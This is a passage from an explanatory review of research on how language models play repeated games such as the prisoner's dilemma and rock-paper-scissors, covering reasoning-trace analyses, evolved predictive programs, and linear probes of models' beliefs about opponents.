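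In one silent game that the paper describes in detail, both agents cooperated at first. In round 6 one defected, in its own words to "probe the opponent's strategy". The other retaliated just as the first returned to cooperation, and they kept responding to each other's last move out of step. By round 20 each had written that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

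Tirapongprasert and colleagues compare the agents to two tit-for-tat controllers that are out of sync. The comparison explains the echo but not the lasting defection. The table shows the moves that follow a single defection in round 6 if no move is reversed, with the first agent's move written first.

| Rule that both agents follow | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
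| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Two defections for each defection | CC | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD |

Two tit-for-tat players keep taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 points each a round. A reversed move can then restore cooperation as easily as it can start mutual defection. Two players with the harsher rule lock into mutual defection by round 8 and earn 1 point each a round. The researchers' comparison with a library of named strategies supports the second reading, because agents without an assigned personality best fitted harsher variants of tit-for-tat, including this rule, across the silent games.

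If the agents did follow such a rule, either could have brought the other back to cooperation by cooperating twice in a row, barring an accidental reversal. Each agent wrote as if the other's hostility were fixed, when its own retaliation was helping to sustain it. This is one game with one small model, so it shows how an echo can arise but not how often. Allowing the same agents to send messages raised their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9 to 22 per cent.

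### Habits in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest reactive rules depend on whether the player has just won or lost. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models for such rules, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. When the models played one another, the next move depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 runs, compared with 36 of 90 people. The models followed their rules more rigidly than people did.

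Matches against two simple programs showed the disadvantage of playing this way. The first program repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its previous one. The second repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move that its previous one beats. On average, people won 2.0 more rounds than the first program and 6.4 more than the second. The models won 4.5 more than the first program but 6.4 fewer than the second, and DeepSeek-R1 won 20.3 fewer than the second.

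A habit that helps against one program can hurt against the other. Suppose a player loses with scissors to rock and then plays paper, which beats rock. The first program repeats rock and loses, while the second switches to scissors and wins. The averages are not enough to tell whether the models had this habit, but they do show that doing well against the first program was not evidence of a general ability to work out opponents.

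### Programs evolved to predict moves

All these descriptions start from rules that somebody already had in mind. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead used a computer to search for rules that fit the moves. Late in 2025 they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot, making 90,000 moves per model. They also used 129,087 moves that 411 people had made against the same bots in an earlier experiment.

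Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule in 90 per cent of rounds. One copies the player's last move, for example, and another cycles from rock to paper to scissors. The hardest of the seven chooses its next move based on its last result and its last change of move. The other eight bots track the player's habits and play to beat the move they predict. A win earns 3 points, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they began to exploit the fixed rules sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. Neither people nor any of the models did much better than chance against the hardest fixed rule. Against the next two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B stayed near chance, while the three stronger models did better. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would, while the stronger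 models won slightly more often.

GPT OSS 120B did worse than people overall, and its win rate fell as the games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect it could not use a long record well. That would fit the strategy-naming tests described earlier, in which longer histories led to worse answers.

To explain the differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. The search began with a program that gives each move a probability of one third. Programs scored higher the simpler they were and the better they predicted moves in games withheld from the fitting. For each player, they then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

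Every chosen program has two main parts. One is a table of values that records how well each move has scored, in most cases separately for each combination of both players' last moves. The other is an opponent model, a table of counts used to predict the opponent's next move. The sizes of these tables differ.

| Player | Values stored | Size of opponent model | What the opponent model counts | Learns from moves not chosen |
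|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | Each of the opponent's moves | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Each of the opponent's moves | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 27 | 9 | Each move, given the opponent's previous one | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 27 | Each move, given the opponent's previous two | Yes |

A larger opponent model helps against the bot that cycles through the three moves. The bot plays each move about a third of the time, so the three-number model fitted to people is no use for predicting its next move. The nine-number model fitted to Gemini soon reflects that paper nearly always follows rock. Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger opponent models probably explain the stronger language models' higher win rates.

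The tables allow other explanations. A program can beat the cycling bot with its value table alone, by learning that scissors wins after the bot has played rock. Against the bot that copies the player, it has to rely on that table, because its opponent models count only what follows the opponent's own moves and so can't represent a rule that depends on the player's. The value table includes the player's last move, so the program can learn that paper wins after it has played rock. It then beats the copying bot without containing any description of the bot's rule.

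The programs for people and for the stronger models also differ in the last column. After each round, the models' programs update the values of all three moves, while the program for people updates only the value of the chosen move. Updating three values per round instead of one could by itself make a player learn faster, so the larger opponent model may explain only part of the stronger models' faster learning.

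The people and the models also had different information. Each prompt gave the model a written record of every earlier round, while people saw each result as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. A smaller fitted table for people may therefore partly reflect the limits of memory. But people knew that the bots' strategies were fixed, which the models' prompt did not mention.

The programs also leave much of the play unexplained. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49, roughly the probability it gave to the model's actual move, while guessing would score 0.33. The programs fitted to the three stronger models predicted one another's players almost equally well, so the data only weakly distinguish a table of nine numbers from one of 27. Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses about how the players decide and suggest looking inside the models for the same mechanisms. The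 models had to return only a move, so the experiment did not test whether they could name the bots' rules.

### New payoffs and new names

A model may have learned from its training data that people usually cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, or that they should defect. Researchers can test for such recall by changing a familiar game. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), using Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, they kept the payoffs but called the moves "stag" and "hare", after another well-known game, the stag hunt. In another, they kept the original move names but used the stag hunt's payoffs.

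| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 < 4 + 4: each earns 4 | Each earns 6 |
| Only one defects | Defector earns 6, cooperator 1 | Defector earns 4, cooperator 1 |
| Both defect | Each earns 2 | Each earns 2 |

The new names made little difference to the stronger models but made Mistral Large less consistent. The new payoffs caused more trouble. Under them, a player scores more by defecting only if the other player also defects. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which had often defected against copies of themselves in the original game, remained cautious even though mutual cooperation was now best for both players.

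This test is informative only for models that defected in the original game. Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 cooperated with copies of themselves in all 16 rounds of that game, so they could get the top score in the stag hunt by continuing to cooperate, without noticing that anything had changed.

Four of the models' opponents were programs, and in the original game defection was the best response to each of them. One always defected and one alternated. The other two, including one listed as a version of tit-for-tat, chose the move with the highest payoff in a single round, which is defection. A model could therefore do very well by defecting regardless of its opponent.

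Georgousis and colleagues also report a round of "opponent comprehension", which they define as the earliest round from which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90 per cent of the remaining rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects meets this standard from round 1 against any opponent, because a defector never earns less than the other player in the same round. Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 often met it in round 1 against the program that always defects, before they had seen any of its moves. The researchers acknowledge that measures based on moves may not reflect a model's reasoning.

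Their altered rock-paper-scissors is a better test of recall. When paper beats rock, the winner gains 3 points and the loser loses 3, while the other results still count for 1. In equilibrium, every move must earn zero on average. If r, p and s are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, the conditions are:

- for rock, s − 3p = 0
- for paper, 3r − s = 0
- for scissors, p − r = 0

The solution is to play rock and paper a fifth of the time each and scissors three fifths of the time. Scissors is the most common move because it beats paper, which the larger prize makes tempting. Many models instead played each move about a third of the time, the well-known solution to the ordinary game. An opponent who always played paper would earn two thirds of a point per round against them on average.

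Other experiments changed the payoffs, with mixed results. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves all best responses unchanged, yet when Huynh and colleagues did this, GPT-4o defected more with smaller payoffs and Mistral Large with larger ones. When Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating, GPT-5 sensibly cooperated less, and at very high costs it defected almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to Forgiver at every cost except the highest. GPT-5's adjustment is evidence that it took the payoffs into account, but a model can do that without learning anything about its opponent.

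### Moves and code

A model can also write its strategy as a program before the game. A computer then runs the program, so researchers can read the rule in the code instead of inferring it from the moves. In *PyGAAMAS*, Morge (2025) asked the same models for single moves, usually 30 times, and for a strategy written in Python. Most of the games lasted only one round. In several games, the moves did not match the code.

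| Task | Model | Moves | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $100 with someone who cannot refuse | GPT-4.5 | Typically keeps $50 | Keeps about $70 |
| Accept or reject $40 out of $100 | Qwen3 | Typically accepts | Rejects anything below $50 |
| Pick the option that pays more whatever the other player does | Qwen3 | Right in 50 to 100% of tries, depending on the prompt | Always wrong |
| Reply to a player who has one clearly better option, despite a tempting wrong answer | GPT-4.5 | Right in 0 to 90% of tries, depending on the prompt | Always right |

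Neither form was consistently better. Code could turn one mistake into a permanent rule, as with Qwen3, or preserve correct reasoning that the model often failed to repeat, as with GPT-4.5. The two forms sometimes gave the same result, as when GPT-4.5 accepted the $40 offer in both.

One task did involve repeated play, and the models had to predict an opponent that always played the same rock-paper-scissors move or repeated a cycle of two or three moves. GPT-4.5 and Mistral Small wrote programs that predict the opponent's most frequent move so far. These programs work against a constant opponent but fail against the cycles. When the models predicted one move at a time, most also did barely better than chance on the cycles. The similar scores do not show that the models were counting frequencies then too, since many other methods would do just as badly.

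In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the models could not write a valid strategy, so Morge could not make the same comparison there. But the disagreements in the simpler games already show that a model's code may not describe how it would play round by round.

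## Good moves before a correct account of the opponent

A player can make the right moves for many rounds with a wrong account of its opponent, or none at all. The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves but allows countless beliefs about an opponent, so most changes of belief don't change the best move.

### The threshold between two moves

In the stag hunt from the last section, for example, each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 1. Suppose the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability p in every round, whatever the player does. On average, cooperating then earns 6p + (1 − p), or 1 + 5p, and defecting earns 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. The two are equal when p is one third.

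| Believed value of p | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Defect |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | Cooperate |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Cooperate |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 3.8 | Cooperate |

The same move is best against every opponent who cooperates more than a third of the time. If an opponent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, a player who estimates 40 per cent is badly wrong but still makes the best move in every round. So does a player who assumes 50 per cent without reading the history.

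A player who does learn from the history can also choose the right moves before it has identified its opponent. The two opponent types from the letter-only prompt play action A with probability 0.28 and 0.63. If A means cooperating, an ideal observer that thinks the types equally likely expects cooperation about 45 per cent of the time, so it cooperates. Against the 0.63 type, this is the right move from round 1, although the observer needs about a dozen rounds to reach odds of 19 to 1 that it is facing that type. Against the 0.28 type, cooperating is wrong, and the observer should switch to defection once it is about 85 per cent sure of that type. This takes about eight rounds on average, a few fewer than it needs to reach 19 to 1.

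The size of this lag, and even its sign, depends on how sure the observer must be before its answer counts. If it only has to name the more likely type, a single defection in round 1 makes it favor the 0.28 type, and it identifies the opponent correctly well before the right move appears.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the player has to compare whole plans. The next table shows the average total each of two simple plans earns if the game has a 70 per cent chance of continuing after each round, as in the prompt from the reasoning-trace study by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube.

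| Opponent | Player always cooperates | Player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 16.7 |
| Always defect | 0 | 3.3 |
| Random | 5 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 7.3 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 7.3 |
| Average of the five | 7.0 | 8.9 |

A player who thinks the five opposing strategies are equally likely should prefer constant defection to constant cooperation. Constant defection also has a higher average payoff than tit-for-tat (7.8) or grim trigger (8.0), although a player who adapts as it learns can do better than any of these. Defection is a reasonable default here, and also the best response to three of the five strategies.

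A player can also stay wrong about its opponent forever. A player who mistakes a tit-for-tat opponent for a grim trigger will cooperate in every round, which is the best response to both, and will never see a move that contradicts the mistake. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, studied players in this position. Each plays a best response to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes players who see only part of what happened, as a model with a ten-round window does, and whose beliefs only have to fit what they have seen.

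Such errors need not hurt the player. Kang credits Norman (2022) with the insight that players only have to predict and respond well along the path that play takes. Similarly, in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, several language models followed a player's true rule more often than chance even after mislabelling the player.

### Reading out belief and move after every sentence

In their reasoning-trace study, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tested how a model's belief about its opponent is related to its move. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the five opponents, reasoning in writing before every move. The researchers cut off each round's reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five strategies the opponent was playing and one about the model's own move. They recorded the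 probabilities of the answer letters, giving one curve for belief and one for the move in every round.

The table compares answers based on the prompt alone with those after the full reasoning. Random guessing would identify the opponent correctly 20 per cent of the time.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before | After | Probability of best move, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
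| Always defect | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The random player is the clearest case of good moves without a correct account. The model chose the best move against it in 87 per cent of rounds but identified it correctly in only 26 per cent, so it chose the best move under a wrong identification in at least about 61 per cent of rounds.

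A lack of evidence can't explain this. A random player's last ten moves almost never fit any of the other four strategies, so an ideal observer with the same ten-round window would soon be nearly certain that the player was random. In rounds 21 to 30, when the window was always full, the model still put that probability at only 0.39 on average.

### Scoring moves against grim trigger

The 0.88 against grim trigger is less impressive than it looks, because the best response is to cooperate before the trigger goes off and defect afterwards.

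The published figures fit a score that switches in this way. The model's probability of defecting averaged 0.63 in the first ten rounds and rose to 0.93 in the last ten. The score could not have exceeded 0.83 if defection had always counted as the best move, and it would have been below 0.4 if cooperation always had.

Against grim trigger, a player can do well on this score and still earn few points. Suppose it cooperates twice, defects in round 3 and never cooperates again. Of its 30 moves, 29 are best responses to the current state of the game, and its behavioural onset is round 4. But it earns 38 points, where cooperating throughout would have earned 90. A high score against grim trigger may therefore show only that the model kept defecting after it had lost the chance of mutual cooperation.

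The low identification score of 0.21 is also weak evidence that the model doesn't understand its opponent. Grim trigger can't be distinguished from two other strategies until the model defects, or once the window contains only mutual defection. An ideal observer choosing among three equally likely strategies would be right only a third of the time.

### Worse play after reasoning

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat, the only one of the five opponents against which defecting is never the best response. The model's probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 to 0.35.

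The 0.71 probably had little to do with understanding the opponent. Before reasoning, the model's probability of defecting was between 0.27 and 0.34 against always cooperate, always defect, random and tit-for-tat. It leaned towards cooperation against all four, which happened to work well against tit-for-tat. Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against every opponent, with probabilities of 0.83, 0.94, 0.87 and 0.65 respectively, though the increase was smallest against tit-for-tat.

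Other models show a similar tendency. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that in each model family it tested from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, the reasoning model cooperated less than the non-reasoning one.

In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. These rounds make up about 46 per cent of all rounds against tit-for-tat. Both figures overstate how often the model had worked out the strategy, because a belief that keeps changing over dozens of sentences will sometimes be right by chance.

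However, some of the identifications the model lost had been firm. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat returned to about 1 near sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67, when the model reread one of its own earlier defections. By sentence 75 that probability had collapsed, and the probability of defecting had begun to rise.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube link these reversals to how the model uses its reasoning. Against always cooperate and always defect, about 31 per cent of the reasoning text is devoted to identifying the opponent. Against less obvious opponents, that share falls by about half, while backtracking and repeating the history take up 46 per cent of the text by the middle of the game and 50 per cent in the late rounds. Sentences that express confusion also become rarer over the game, whether or not the model is right. The researchers call this premature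 commitment, meaning that once the model settles on a wrong belief, it rarely reconsiders it.

Their evidence that models commit prematurely within a single round is weaker than it appears. They count a belief as settled once it no longer departs from its final value, so by definition the model does not revise a settled belief later in that round. Beliefs about tit-for-tat also settled late, at a median of 88 per cent of the way through the reasoning, while beliefs about always defect settled earliest and were the most accurate.

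The pattern outside games is different. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that committing to an answer early goes with more flaws in the reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple model of how this could happen. A language model draws a first hypothesis, and everything it writes afterwards is more likely to agree with that hypothesis than to contradict it. This account does not fit the games against always cooperate, where identification rose from 2 to 88 per cent during the reasoning, so any lock-in there came after the language model had changed its hypothesis.

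The reason the model gets stuck across rounds is clearer. The prompt lists earlier moves but not earlier reasoning, so the model can't remember a wrong conclusion. But its defections stay in the record, and tit-for-tat answers each one with a defection. Mutual defections then fill the window, so the opponent looks like one that always defects.

An ideal player would also be unsure at that point, but it would run the one-point test described earlier, cooperating once and then defecting while it waits for the reply. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, the player can return to cooperation for good and expect a total of 6.9 points from the start of the test instead of 3.3. The test is worth running if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 22 per cent, and here it is about 33 per cent. Defecting round after round is therefore a mistake, even though the short window can excuse the wrong label.

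### Belief first within a round

The same study also found that the model settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move, which seems to contradict the idea that good moves can come first. Within a round, the belief settled at a median of 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against always defect, 40 per cent against always cooperate, 67 per cent against random, 82 per cent against grim trigger and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. The move settled at a median of 98 per cent. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in belief, though the difference was small for the opponents the model found hard to identify.

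Although the model forms a belief before it moves in each round, that belief can be wrong even when the move is right. Suppose that in round 5 the model wrongly decides that a random opponent always defects, and then defects, which is the right move against a random player too. If it keeps defecting but doesn't recognize the opponent as random until round 18, its right moves began 13 rounds before its correct belief.

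The averages by stage of the game show where this happened.

| Opponent | Probability of the true strategy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 | Probability of defecting, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Always cooperate | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Against the random opponent, the model was already likely to defect while it still gave the correct strategy almost no probability. Against an opponent that always cooperated, its belief about the opponent and its choice of move improved together, reaching 0.98 and 0.92 in the middle ten rounds. In one of those games, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. The averages don't show the round at which belief and move became stable in each game, so the comprehension lag can't be calculated from them.

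The move's late date may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also cut off models' reasoning after each sentence, but on mathematics, science and logic problems. They dated an answer to the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. On average, that sentence came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. For Gemma 4 26B, it often came after only 13 to 23 per cent of the text.

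Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube date a move to the point after which its probability stops changing. A late rise in confidence can delay that point. In round 14 of one game against an opponent that always cooperates, the model's belief about the opponent settled around the middle of the reasoning. The probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences and stayed high. By the other measure, that move would probably have settled near the middle too.

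A model might also choose its move first and write a justification afterwards. To check whether the written sentences matter, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube removed them one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Nearby sentences always affect each other more, so they counted a link between two sentences only if the effect was at least eight times the average for pairs the same distance apart.

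In the round 14 example, the sentences about the opponent were densely linked because several separate readings of the history contributed to the same conclusion. The sentences that led to the move formed a single chain. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) had already found that a few sentences, typically those that plan or backtrack, have an outsized influence on the rest of a model's reasoning.

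Removing sentences from a model's reasoning shows that the text affects what the model writes next. But it cannot prove that the model's belief about its opponent caused the move, because it does not change only that belief. Reading the history could have changed both the belief and the move, with the belief changing first.

### Concepts that the model did not write down

A model that plays well but mislabels its opponent might have a correct account that it never states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found information about the opponent inside models that was more accurate than what the models reported. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube searched for ideas that models had not stated, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a model's activations in a given layer affect the words it later produces, and turns those activations into a ranked list of words.

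In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, the lens picked up forms of the word "exploit" 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote it. In 96.9 per cent of rounds, words such as "vulnerable" and "sucker" were among the lens's top 20 at some point but did not appear in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about punishment in 70.6 per cent of rounds.

These ideas do not amount to a hidden identification of the opponent. The researchers divided each round's reasoning into 40 segments and counted those containing punishment words. These words appeared in 74.2 per cent of segments against the random player, which never punishes, compared with 70.4 per cent against tit-for-tat and 68.4 per cent against grim trigger, which both do. The words seem to reflect how threatening the opponent's moves looked to the model. A general worry about exploitation would also help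 explain why the model defected when it was unsure, though nobody has tested this by removing the worry and checking whether the move changes.

### When a lucky default counts as a lag

One could object that a default move that happens to suit the opponent does not show a lag between good play and understanding. A program that prints "defect" without reading the history has a behavioural onset of round 1 against a random player, but it never identifies the opponent. Saying that the program plays well before it understands would be misleading, since it is not progressing towards understanding.

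The objection is right about that program but only partly applies to the model. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, defection is a sensible choice for a player that doesn't know its opponent's strategy, so a model that reasons its way there has done more than get lucky. Its account may also have been partly right. Knowing that a random player doesn't react is enough to choose defection against it, and a model that answers "always defect" is right that the opponent doesn't react, even though it names the wrong strategy. The five-way question can't distinguish this partial understanding from a blind default, but asking whether the opponent reacts to the model's moves could.

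Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay best. Its developers held that bodily signals guide people to good choices before they know enough to choose well, but later researchers reported that people gain this knowledge much earlier. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, asked people what they knew after every ten choices and found that they knew which decks were better before they began choosing well. People's beliefs also seem to fit their play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found them generally accurate and consistent with the strategies people chose.

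Models have different defaults, so the same opponent can test one model but not another. In tests that Affonso published in April 2026, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 1.0 per cent after a defection. Near-constant defection suits three of the five opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. This works against tit-for-tat and against grim trigger before it has been triggered, but fails against always cooperate.

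Models' default behaviour also changes between generations. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A lag measured in one model could therefore disappear in its successor even if both understood their opponents equally well.

To test whether a model can play well before it has a correct account of its opponent, the opponent must be one against which the model's default move is wrong. Tit-for-tat is a good test for a model that tends to defect, and always cooperate is a good test for one that tends to cooperate. The reasoning-trace study found no sign that good moves came before a correct account with either opponent. The model got worse against tit-for-tat. Against always cooperate, it leaned towards cooperation before reasoning, and its moves improved only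 as its beliefs did. The evidence for good moves without a correct account comes from random and grim trigger, where the model's habit of defecting under uncertainty was enough to produce them.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can't beat some opponents by repeating one move. One of the adaptive bots used by Wang and colleagues counts which move the player tends to make after each of its own moves. If the player always chooses paper, the bot will soon play scissors in nearly every round. A player that consistently wins more than it loses against this bot therefore can't be repeating one move. This does not prove that the player understands the bot, since payoffs can rise without accurate forecasts.

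A cleaner test would use two opponents whose cooperation rates fall on either side of the threshold where the best move changes. With the stag hunt payoffs, a model could play some games against an opponent that cooperates 28 per cent of the time and others against one that cooperates 63 per cent of the time. Before each move, it would name the opponent's type in a separate copy of the conversation. A model that cooperates by default will make the right move against the second opponent from round 1, even if it has learned nothing about that opponent. Against the first, it has to switch to defection. If it switches around round 8 but reaches 95 per cent confidence in the right type only around round 12, then it learned to make good moves from the opponent's play before it could identify the opponent correctly.

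## Knowing the opponent's strategy without saying or using it

A model can work out its opponent's strategy correctly and still play badly. Its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may also contain accurate information about the opponent that its answers leave out. An experimenter who relies on the answers would then conclude that the model understood its opponent later than it did, and one who relies on the moves might not notice that it understood at all.

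In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu examine both problems. They call what is lost between the record of play and the model's beliefs the "observation-belief gap", and what is lost between those beliefs and its moves the "belief-action gap". They mainly studied the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, because researchers cannot read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.

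### Reading a belief from activations

Just before a model picks its move, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that makes a prediction from one such list, h. It computes Wh + b by multiplying the activations by the weights in W, adding up the results, and adding a constant, b. A further step turns the totals into probabilities. Researchers train the probe on activations from many games, adjusting its weights until its predictions closely match the right answers, and leave the model unchanged. They then test the probe on new games. If it still predicts well, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

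For the repeated game, Sobotka and colleagues generated 4,000 records of up to 30 rounds, with random payoffs and two actions, A and B. The opponent played A with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each game. A program made both players' moves in the record, so the model chose only the next one. The researchers also trained probes to find a Nash equilibrium from the payoffs, an opponent's card in a small poker game, and the player who does not know the secret word in the party game The Chameleon. They identified the secret word without a probe, by comparing the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words.

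They then asked the model the same questions in words, a method they call a verbal probe. When asked about the opponent's strategy, the model had to state the probability of each action.

The linear readings were more accurate than the model's answers on all of the five targets except the secret word, the only target without a trained probe.

The wording of the question, which asks for the opponent's "most likely policy", may explain part of the difference for the opponent's strategy. If the opponent has played A in both of two rounds, the policy that makes this record most likely is to play A every time. A model that answers 100 per cent is therefore correct as the question is worded. But because the true probabilities are spread evenly, that answer has an average error of 0.25, while an estimate of 75 per cent would have an average error of 0.16. The probe could learn this from thousands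 of games, but the model got no examples. The wording matters less in longer records, and it cannot explain the results for the poker card or the odd one out.

The way a model is asked to predict its opponent's move can greatly change its accuracy. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) found this in *Position* with Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, whose partner in rock-paper-scissors played the same move for 100 rounds. When the researchers let the model continue the written record, it predicted the partner's move 96.7 per cent of the time. When they asked for the prediction as a question, accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent. When the model had to reason step by step first, accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, no better than guessing. An experimenter who used only the last method would have concluded that the model had not noticed the repetition.

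### Identification in several steps

Sobotka and colleagues also made the opponent harder to identify. In the easiest version, the prompt gives the rate at which each of two possible types plays A, such as 0.28 and 0.63. In the next version, each type has one rate for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the hardest version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, and the model has to work out how often a player with those payoffs would play A in equilibrium.

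The last column of the table gives the approximate number of rounds an ideal observer would need to reach odds of 19 to 1, calculated from the example prompt for each version.

| Information about the two types | Accuracy of the larger models | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| One rate each | Above 75% | 12 |
| Separate rates for red and blue rounds | Below 65% | 3 to 4 |
| Payoffs only | Similar or lower, sometimes near chance | More than 35 |

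In the red-and-blue version, the models did worse even though the evidence in the example is much stronger, so they seem to have had trouble combining the steps. The low accuracy in the payoff version is harder to interpret. In the example, one type plays A about 51 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, so even an ideal observer would often confuse them after 15 or 20 rounds. This may explain only part of the result, because other games had other payoffs. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe than the linear one, lost accuracy in the same way, so the linear probe's simplicity was not the main cause.

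### Updates that drift from Bayes' rule

An accurate belief should also change by the right amount after each move. If the first type plays A at a rate of 0.28 and the second at 0.63, each A multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Each B multiplies the odds of the first type by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95. These moves shift the natural log odds by 0.81 and 0.67, and the shifts are the same size in round 2 as in round 20.

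To see whether a model's beliefs follow these steps, Sobotka and colleagues compare two quantities after every move a. If b(z) is the model's probability for type z, and type z plays a with probability π(a | z), then:

- the actual update is log[b(z)/b(z′)] after the move minus log[b(z)/b(z′)] before it
- the update under Bayes' rule is log[π(a | z)/π(a | z′)]

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the actual updates and the correct ones across many games at the same round. It equals 1 if the actual updates are proportional to the correct ones. Updates can be proportional and still too small, so the researchers also report the slope of the line relating the two, which should be 1 too.

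In early rounds, beliefs decoded from the activations followed Bayes' rule much better than stated beliefs did. This is the study's closest evidence on timing, and it suggests that a model can understand its opponent's strategy before its answers show it. The study does not report when the decoded or the stated beliefs first identified the strategy correctly, so the size of any delay is unknown.

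The advantage did not last. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The coefficient for stated beliefs also fell. In Llama, the decoded updates began at about the right size but then became too small, so the model reacted less and less to new evidence.

One possible cause is that the model tracks the share of A's in the record instead of the odds. Bayes' rule gives the second and twentieth moves the same weight, but the second can change the share by as much as a half and the twentieth by at most a twentieth.

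In round 15, a probe on Llama's activations also learned to recover the opponent's first and most recent moves faster than those in the middle. Against an opponent with a fixed probability of cooperating, all moves are equally informative, so a player that neglects the middle ones wastes evidence. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a game and defecting in between.

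### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A trained probe might find information about the opponent's strategy that the model never uses. Finding it wouldn't be enough to show that the model knows the strategy, since even a written record of the game contains everything needed to identify tit-for-tat.

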